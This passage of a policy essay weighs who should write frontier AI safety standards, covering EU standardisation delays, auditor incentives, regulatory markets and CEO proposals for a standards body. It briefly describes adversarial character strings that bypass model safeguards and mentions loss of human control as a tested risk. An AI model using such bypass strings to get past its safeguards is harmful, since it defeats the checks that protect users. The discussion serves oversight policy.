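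The Commission considers a standard part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. On that view, EN 18286 became part of EU law on 14 October 2026, and anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for a free copy.

The ruling may not help people who want to know how the committee reached its decisions. The Commission argues that it must refuse requests for working drafts, minutes and similar documents if disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. If JTC 21 chose the error rate over the impact ratio as its test of fairness, for example, a women's rights group could read the final rule but might never learn who had argued for that test or why.

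The public can see a draft during the enquiry but may have to pay for a copy. DIN sells the risk management draft from €173.40, while Greece's standards body put the text of prEN 18286 on its consultation website.

The 2024 ruling could also discourage shared standards. ISO and IEC rely partly on selling their documents, and if the EU cited one of them, the public could demand free access to it. The two bodies may therefore prefer to keep their AI standards out of the Official Journal, even where the content would suit the Act. Governments that want one text for several countries may have to fund it another way.

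### A faster route for general-purpose models

The EU used a different method for companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, civil society groups and national officials. Drafting began in September 2024, and the Commission published the code in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

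The companies that signed the code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The code serves much the same purpose as a standard, but the experts didn't need the agreement of national standards bodies. They could listen to everyone and then decide, whereas JTC 21 has to build a consensus. The code is also free to read.

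Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but it has less legal effect than a harmonised standard because only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so developers may have to rely on the code for years.

Developers also have to do more of the interpretation themselves. For example, one commitment is to assign responsibility for serious risks, divided into overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. More than a year after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed what this meant and added a detailed checklist. The code also lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which was the most contentious issue the experts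 could have tried to settle.

### Is delegation to blame for the delay?

Industry benefited from the late standards, because vendors of high-risk systems such as the hiring tool gained 16 months without the new duties. That doesn't prove that companies on the committee caused the delay. Outsiders have little evidence either way, because the minutes are secret and the Ombudsman investigated the Commission's conduct, not the companies' motives.

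Adam Leon Smith offers more ordinary explanations: the number and complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large and diverse committee, and requests for standards on subjects with no established method. For instance, a test for human oversight is hard to standardise if researchers haven't agreed on how to measure oversight.

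Smith also notes that European standards are often late in other fields. The revision of a cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Standards for the cybersecurity of radio equipment gained legal effect only in 2025, and until then nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments. Since even standards for an old technology like cement are delayed, the novelty of AI can't be the only problem. The European system of consensus among national bodies seems to be slow too.

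The code of practice shows that a government can delegate the details and get them quickly. But the code was easier to write than JTC 21's standards, because it applies to a small number of developers and leaves many measurements to them. JTC 21 has to write rules for thousands of companies in fields from hiring to policing, and regulators must be able to check compliance.

It is also unclear whether officials would have been faster. The Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" when harmonised standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to do so, but would reconsider if finished standards failed its review.

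Some of the difficulty comes from what the EU chose to delegate. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, which opened the inquiry, observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. Engineers have no special authority to decide, for example, how large a gap in an AI system's results between men and women is acceptable. A government copying the EU could save time by settling such questions in law before commissioning standards.

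In October 2026, the Commission proposed reforming the whole standard-setting system to make it faster and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Both aims are sensible, but they conflict, because each new group involved is another that has to agree.

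## Should industry write the detailed standards?

Industry should write some of the detailed standards. Companies know their own models best, so they should propose test methods and help revise them. Governments should decide how much risk is acceptable and enforce the rules. The people who run the tests shouldn't depend on the tested company for their income. The choice of test method can settle a question about risk without anybody noticing, so a public body needs to approve the methods too.

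### The case for industry

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments have a "technical deficit", because legislators and officials struggle to turn legal aims into technical requirements quickly. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic. One of their examples is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Red teams can use software to find strings of apparently meaningless characters that bypass a model's safeguards when added to a question. An official who had never seen this attack wouldn't think of requiring a test for it.

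Governments can learn some of this. But the Network of AI safety institutes left attacks on safeguards out of its guidance on running tests, while developers constantly have to defend their products against them.

Companies can also revise a test faster than a legislature can amend a law. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, and argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". That is a good reason to keep test details out of statutes, but it doesn't follow that industry should write them. Private standard-setting can be slow, as the EU's committee has shown, and public bodies are sometimes quick.

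In China, for example, a state-authorised standards body turned the 2023 rules on generative AI into exact tests, according to Hadfield and Clark. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Some of those refusals serve political censorship, and the effect on the models' quality and cost is unknown. A one-party state also has fewer people to persuade. Still, officials there set a pass mark, which the Network hasn't done.

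Finally, companies already work across borders. A developer can use the same test in London, Seoul and San Francisco without waiting for a treaty, and if its rivals adopt that test, governments have a common standard to build on. However, such a test spreads because companies find it acceptable, and it may not protect anyone.

### The case against

A company that writes the test for its own product has an obvious reason to choose one the product will pass, and it can do so without cheating. In an earlier example, a model that solved 20% of tasks with one attempt each was expected to solve 89% with ten. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could reasonably argue that benchmarks are normally run with one attempt per task.

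Competition between companies may not prevent lenient standards, although supporters of industry standards can argue that rivals will keep each other honest. A competitor on the committee would object to a test that made another company's model look better than it is, but it has no such reason to object to a lenient test that saves every company money. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now promotes independent audits, as saying that AI companies "kind of write their own rules".

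Large companies may also write rules that are too strict for their smaller rivals. If a standard requires an assessment that costs $5 million a year, a developer with $2 billion in revenue spends 0.25% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends 25%. The large company can sincerely support this standard as a safety measure and still gain from it.

Exemptions can solve most of this problem. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, applies its most expensive duties only to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The start-up would be exempt from these duties. A small company could still build a dangerous model, so the bill requires all developers above its computing threshold to publish risk assessments and report serious incidents.

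The public has a weaker voice than industry in private standard-setting. The membership of the EU's AI committee is in dispute, but there is earlier evidence from accounting, where a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the rules for American companies. Hadfield and Clark cite 2005 research by Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe, who found that industry groups sent an average of 60–65% of the responses to FASB's discussion papers and drafts. The board doesn't have to count responses as votes, so a good argument from one pension fund could outweigh 20 letters from companies. But it can only consider arguments that somebody has the time and money to make, so governments that rely on private standards should pay for consumer groups and independent researchers to take part.

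The most serious objection is that engineers end up making value judgements. Hadfield and Clark call this the "democratic deficit". They criticise an ISO/IEC technical report that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI systems. Elsewhere in the economy, they argue, what counts as discrimination is decided by judges, juries and specialist regulators, who are ultimately accountable to the public. They think technical standard-setting is "simply inappropriate" for regulating discrimination.

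This goes slightly too far. Engineers can usefully calculate the hiring tool's impact ratio and error rate, and explain how changes to the tool would affect each figure. They act as legislators only when they choose which figure the vendor must improve. A standard could define both measures and leave that choice to a regulator.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as red-teaming, security and research on risks to society. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well 16 companies had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the material each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence.

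The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores probably understate what companies did, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. A company might protect its weights well without publishing how. Apple had joined only in July 2024, so it had about five months to show results, and some of the other companies hardly develop models. The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, since a company could have scored a point for something it would have done anyway.

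Even so, the White House created no way to monitor the commitments, and more than a year later outsiders couldn't tell whether most companies were protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that suit each type of company and that the public can check. The Seoul commitments were easier to check because each company had to publish a document.

### What happens when companies pay their own assessors?

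A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for ratings. Moody's began charging the borrowers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. The four-year gap let researchers compare the two ways of charging.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only where the conflict of interest was greater, such as where a borrower probably paid higher fees.

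Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after the agencies began charging borrowers, they predicted defaults more accurately and quickly relative to agencies that investors paid. S&P may have been too harsh before, or the extra income may have paid for better analysis. Concern for their reputations probably kept both agencies fairly honest when they rated ordinary companies, whose defaults everyone could see.

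Reputation did much less to restrain credit rating agencies in the 2000s, when banks were bundling home loans into complex securities. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex products. It also released documents showing that Moody's and S&P had ignored their internal warnings about the mortgage market, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

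The majority of the inquiry commission called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", according to Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*. Four members dissented. Both agencies later settled with the US government over inflated mortgage ratings, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). Frontier AI resembles mortgage securities more than ordinary bonds, because the products are new and complicated, most of the work comes from a few large clients, and a mistake may go unnoticed until it has done serious damage.

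Having the users of a rating pay for it doesn't fully remove conflicts of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which raters paid by investors favoured their clients' positions, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could check the raters' work.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence on how to fix the problem. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and regulators could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But people at the plants said they could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

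In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants. Each plant in the group had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, and independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

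Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80%, to roughly 6%. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so the incentives explain the improvement better than the auditors' characters do.

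The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses, because every plant in the new system got all of them. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a test of a frontier model. Still, an AI institute could copy the whole package at moderate cost, for example by rerunning a random sample of tasks. In Gujarat, the government set the pollution limits and private firms took the measurements.

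### How do accounting standards become law?

International accounting standards are the best precedent for having a private body write AI standards that many countries accept. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes them. The EU, the UK, Canada, Australia and South Korea require listed companies to use them or a national version, and Japan allows companies to use them. The US makes its own companies follow the rules of its Financial Accounting Standards Board, but since 2007 it has let foreign companies file accounts under the IASB's standards without converting them to US rules.

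The European Commission has to adopt each standard from the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) into EU law, after expert advice and a vote by national governments. In 2004 it adopted a standard on financial instruments but left out some passages that banks and their supervisors objected to. Britain has had its own approval board since it left the EU. A private board can therefore write one text for many countries while each government keeps the right to refuse it.

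Public approval has its own dangers. In October 2008, as bank shares collapsed, European governments pressed the IASB to relax its rules. The board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets, so they no longer had to report every fall in market price. Banks could backdate the change to July. Politicians had weakened a private standard to help an industry, which is the opposite of what critics of private standards usually fear. A government under pressure to help its AI companies could do the same. Requiring it to publish its reasons and the technical advice it received would at least make this more embarrassing.

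### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want private companies to enforce standards as well as write them. They first proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their scheme, a government would decide what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. Each AI company would have to hire one. The private regulator would write the detailed requirements, check that the company met them and penalise it if it didn't. The government would measure the results and take away the licence of any private regulator that didn't achieve the outcome.

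The scheme could help countries cooperate without agreeing on a standard. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for fairness. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses a human jury. One country licenses all seven, a second rejects the jury, and a third rejects the three that look only at training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, though it may have to meet a different target in each.

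Critics worry that private regulators would compete on leniency. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that under the current American proposals, developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. One precedent is US finance before 2008, when the government let financial firms choose their regulators in what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called "a race to the weakest supervisor".

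Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they would all have to achieve the government's outcomes to keep their licences. Each would also have a reason to report a rival that cheated. They admit that this depends on governments being willing to spend money on oversight and revoke licences, and they cite the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX as warnings. They also accept that a market may not work if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI.

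Hadfield and Clark's reply is convincing for self-driving cars, because a government can count crashes and compare one private regulator's clients with another's. It is much weaker for biological weapons. Nobody can count attacks that haven't happened, and by the time a government had enough evidence from outcomes to revoke a licence, many people might be dead. Hadfield and Clark would rely on a group of experts to judge whether a red-teaming company's methods give high confidence. That is sensible, but it means the government is again judging methods, which they thought it did badly.

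How governments pay private regulators also matters. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, modelled a regulatory market with game theory. They assumed that AI companies can see how careful a private regulator is before deciding whether to take risks. A simplified example with invented figures shows why a bounty for catching unsafe companies can backfire:

- Careful inspection costs $1 million per company, and careless inspection costs nothing. Companies behave safely when they face a careful inspector and cut corners when they face a careless one, who never notices.
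- The government pays a bounty of $3 million for each unsafe company caught. The careful inspector finds nobody to catch and loses $1 million. The careless inspector catches nobody either but loses nothing, so carelessness pays better.
- The government instead pays $3 million for every company inspected, unless it later finds that the inspector missed something. The careful inspector now makes $2 million. The careless one makes $3 million if the government doesn't find out and nothing if it does.

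Under the last arrangement, careful inspection pays better only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures. Bova and colleagues call such payments "vigilant incentives" and accept that they require a government that can monitor AI well. In their model, a regulatory market balanced safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation did. But they assumed 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, whereas only a handful of companies make frontier models.

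AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they judged the risks badly. This would give assessors a much better incentive to judge the risk of ordinary accidents accurately. But the damages from a disaster that killed thousands could exceed everything the insurer owned, and the insurer would have no past claims to use in setting a price.

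### Who should do each task?

Several American legislatures have taken up parts of the idea. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to take steps to select and regulate independent verification organisations by January 2028. The governor signed it in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five such organisations. The FRONTIER Act would make independent verification compulsory for the largest developers, but it has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares the Act's division of labour with the one the evidence above supports.

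| Task | Who should lead | What the FRONTIER Act would do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing test methods | Developers, testers and researchers, with public approval | Verifiers propose methods when they apply for a licence, and the Commerce Department judges them |
| Setting thresholds of acceptable risk | Legislators, or a regulator that answers to them | The law sets a general test, and developers choose the thresholds in their own frameworks |
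| Running tests | Independent testers, and government institutes for the most dangerous abilities | The largest developers hire licensed verifiers |
| Enforcing | Public authorities | The US attorney general and participating states seek fines, and the commerce secretary can restrict a model |

Proposing methods is the safest task to leave to industry, because outsiders can examine a method and reject it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because it uses industry's specialists while officials set the licensing criteria. BSA, a software trade group, worries that California will favour particular methods before they are mature. That concern is reasonable, so approval should be temporary and cover more than one method where possible. But if no public body approves methods, developers will choose their own, which also favours some methods over others.

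Thresholds need public authority, because they determine how much danger people have to accept for the benefit of others. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for setting one public standard, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. But a model could meet this standard and still pose a serious risk of mass death. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce benefits worth $50 billion and values a human life at $10 million. If the model has a 4% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, the expected harm is $40 billion, so the model meets the standard.

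Few voters would accept that risk. A stricter verifier could value lives more highly or doubt the forecast of benefits, but then a private organisation would be setting the threshold. Legislators could avoid this by adding a firm upper limit on the probability of mass casualties, though testers can only estimate that probability roughly. Defenders of California's law would instead let companies set thresholds for now.

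Developers have to test their own models during training, since nobody else is there to do it, and they should share the results. But their own tests shouldn't be the only evidence that a model is safe to release. The trade group NetChoice has objected that compulsory audits and data-sharing under a bipartisan federal bill could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk, as they do for accountants. A government institute is probably the better choice for tests related to biological weapons, because it can use classified information.

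Enforcement is the clearest case for public authority. Hadfield and Clark partly disagree and would let private regulators collect fines. But a private regulator that depends on its clients' fees would find it awkward to fine them heavily, and a fined client could switch to another regulator. Private regulators should be able to order corrections and report violations, while a public authority decides on the punishment.

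### What campaigners and companies are asking for

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they urge Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, to make independent audits compulsory, and to let states keep the right to pass stricter laws. They argue that recent incidents involving AI agents, and accounts from whistleblowers, show that voluntary promises are not enough.

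Industry is divided on independent assessment of AI. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments and called California's new laws a step in the right direction. In 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who had long favoured leaving AI regulation to industry, called for a market in AI testing companies. BSA wants policymakers to establish where independent verification is necessary before they regulate the organisations that do it. NetChoice opposes what it calls an "aggressive auditing regime".

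OpenAI and the campaigners therefore agree that outside assessment of frontier models should be mandatory. They may still disagree about who sets the standard for passing and whether states can add their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A single federal rule would be simpler for developers, but the signatories don't want Congress to replace strong state laws with a weaker national one.

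The letter's signatories want government to set the standards, but they don't ask officials to write every test, so industry could still do much of the technical work. A law would meet their main demand if companies proposed methods and a public body approved the methods, set the thresholds and enforced both.

### What must the law provide?

People who want industry to write the detailed standards often add that it should do so within a clear regulatory framework. At least six conditions would make such a framework clear enough to rely on.

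The law should state the required outcomes in terms that someone can check. For the hiring tool, a rule to "treat applicants fairly" would let the vendor choose whichever measure suits it. The legislature should say whether it cares about selection rates, error rates or both, and what the vendor must do if the two conflict. For frontier models, it should name the harms to prevent and say how much risk is too much.

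A public body should approve each standard before it has legal effect, as the EU does with accounting standards. The body should publish its reasons and be able to reject part of a text. It also needs enough specialists to notice when a technical choice, such as the number of attempts in a test, makes a model look safer than it is. Approval should expire after a year or two so that outdated tests don't stay in force through neglect.

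Testers need guaranteed access to companies' models and records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) argues that regulation should give auditors the right to see proprietary information about a model and its data. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could see unredacted records at any time. Without such rights, testers depend on a company's goodwill. METR, a non-profit evaluator, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This doesn't show that METR was biased, but a company with more to hide could refuse to help.

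Developers should fund testers indirectly. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on developers that together earn $100 billion a year would raise $100 million annually. Companies that issue shares in the US already pay a compulsory fee that funds FASB. A public body could use the levy to assign and pay testers, as in Gujarat, so a developer couldn't punish a strict tester by hiring another. Testers also move between jobs, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors join companies they have audited, and limits on selling those companies other services. It also warns that excluding everyone with industry experience could leave too few qualified auditors.

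If industry fails to produce an acceptable standard on time, a default rule should take effect automatically. The EU had no such rule and postponed its law, which rewarded companies for the delay whether or not they caused it. Officials could draft the default when they first ask industry for a standard. For hiring tools, it might require vendors to publish both impact ratios and error rates. For frontier models, it might require a government institute's test and a cautious threshold. A hurried default could be clumsy, but companies that disliked it would have a good reason to finish a better standard.

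Penalties should exceed the profit from breaking the rules, and they should apply to verifiers as well as developers. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

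## Which designs have been proposed for a frontier AI standards body?

The heads of the three leading American AI developers have each proposed a design. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the US government to have the power to block dangerous models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum led by the United States. Officials, senators and think tanks have also proposed plans. As of early December 2026, none of these bodies existed.

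### The lunch at Evian

All three men presented their ideas to the G7 leaders at a closed lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, on 17 June 2026. Five days earlier, the US government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, so the other leaders had good reason to want predictable rules.

Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Altman asked for an international forum that would set standards for testing, analyse risks impartially and help governments cooperate. An unnamed source told CNBC that Amodei also wanted democracies to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excludes China, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

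The Next Web reports that two people told CNBC anonymously that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, accepted the idea of American leadership. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI official, Carney likened Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB, which Carney chaired for seven years, coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries but has no legal power over them. If he meant the comparison seriously, he had in mind a body with less power than a regulator and with members beyond the democracies, since China belongs to the FSB.

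Much of what outsiders know about the lunch comes from the companies, which wanted it to look like a success. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that there "really is a coalescing" around a forum for democracies (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, was vaguer, telling the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something" (AP report in Newsday, 2026). A day later he described a consensus on finding "a way to align standards between the democracies" (Hemmadi, 2026).

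The G7 leaders made no binding commitment. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, announced that they would work on a platform where democracies could "jointly establish common standards", and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The written record is less detailed. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers to discuss the risks of AI and cyber experts to share more information. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes a unanimous agreement on "common standards" for assessing AI models, but the quoted passage doesn't specify who would write them.

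Progress since then has been slow. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still talking to his counterparts about setting up an organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). When the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, four months after the lunch, the G7 was still considering whether to have a group. Their chair's statement mentioned a high-level expert group as one option, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*.

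### Hassabis's industry-funded body

Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. Under it, the US would create a standards body that writes tests for frontier models and runs them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Industry would provide most of the money. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and open-source development, and hopes the body will be operating before the end of 2026.

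At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. This requirement would cover foreign models and open ones, which anybody can download, but not models below the frontier. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers on them at first, then develop its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model on the answers.

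Hassabis would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores, whereas the EU and California mainly use the amount of computing power used to train it. Scores are the better guide in principle, because they would catch a dangerous model trained with little computing power. But someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the model needs a review, and a developer could deliberately run them badly. The model in the earlier example solved 20% of its tasks with one attempt each and 89% with ten. If the threshold were 50%, that model would count as frontier with ten attempts but not with one, so the standards body would have to fix the number of attempts.

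Hassabis doesn't specify who decides what counts as a pass. If the board decides, a private organisation will set the threshold of acceptable risk, which should be a job for public authorities.

The plan also lets the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks become serious enough. Congress would probably have to authorise this, because rival companies that agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking competition law.

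### How FINRA works, and how well

Hassabis models his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA, which makes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms under government supervision. It also licenses their staff and inspects their books. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information.

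Firms pay for FINRA through fees that depend largely on their size and trading. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to be a member, so firms can't avoid the fees by refusing to join. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, explains that FINRA derives its authority from the SEC, which "essentially farms out oversight" to it. FINRA is therefore much less private than it sounds. Hassabis's body would resemble it only if Congress made membership compulsory and gave an agency the power to overrule the board.

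FINRA's record is mixed. Between 2003 and 2005 it received credible warnings from at least five sources that Allen Stanford, a Texan financier, was selling fraudulent certificates of deposit. It failed to investigate properly, partly because staff doubted that the certificates counted as securities, and the fraud grew to about $7 billion before it collapsed in 2009. But the SEC, a government agency, did no better, even though its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

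FINRA's discipline is also fairly lenient. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied its public records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA published the records so that customers could avoid bad advisers, but many customers evidently didn't check them.

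FINRA is a shaky model for a frontier AI body because it has thousands of members and can offend any one of them without risking much of its income. If five developers funded an AI body equally and one stopped paying, the body would lose a fifth of its income, so the fees would have to be compulsory from the start.

The other difference is speed. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body can't use government power without government oversight. An AI body that barred a model from the market might face the same objection. If the review took a year, the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Congress could solve this by letting an official suspend a model at once and review the evidence within weeks.

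### Amodei's power to block a model

Amodei set out a stricter plan in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It follows the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can keep an unsafe aircraft on the ground. Developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to let a qualified outsider test them for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over the AI
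- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* summarises this as a federal agency that can block models from its first day. The essay is more flexible, since either an agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. The second option is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. In both versions the government decides whether to block a model, which is the main advantage over Hassabis's plan.

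Anthropic's draft legislation was weaker than the essay. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential version that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic promised to rewrite. The word "imminent" would be a serious obstacle to blocking a model. A model that can help someone make a pathogen may be dangerous for months before anybody tries, and until then the developer's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent.

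In November Amodei went further again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted evaluators inside the laboratories and the government to have the power to block risky training, as well as mandatory risk assessments and outside tests. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This addresses a gap in Hassabis's plan, which starts shortly before release and so does little about models used only inside a company.

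David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, opposes all of these proposals. In August he called a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would have to wait for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

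Whether queues form depends on staffing. Suppose six developers each release three frontier models a year, and every review takes 30 days. That makes 540 days of reviewing a year, so on an average day the agency would have one or two models to test. Three teams could cope unless several developers released models in the same month. Sacks's argument about China is stronger, because a 30-day delay would lose some ground in a race this close, though a company can use part of the time to fix what the testers find.

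As for regulatory capture, Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could get through a complex certification process far more easily than start-ups and open-source developers, though a high threshold would exempt most of these. The November plan is also an unlikely way to capture a regulator, since it would slow Anthropic's own research, although a company near the front may not mind a rule that slows everybody. The leaked bill is better evidence for Sacks's charge. Congress should write its own law when a company drafts the one that will govern it and the draft gives officials less power than the company's chief executive has called for in public.

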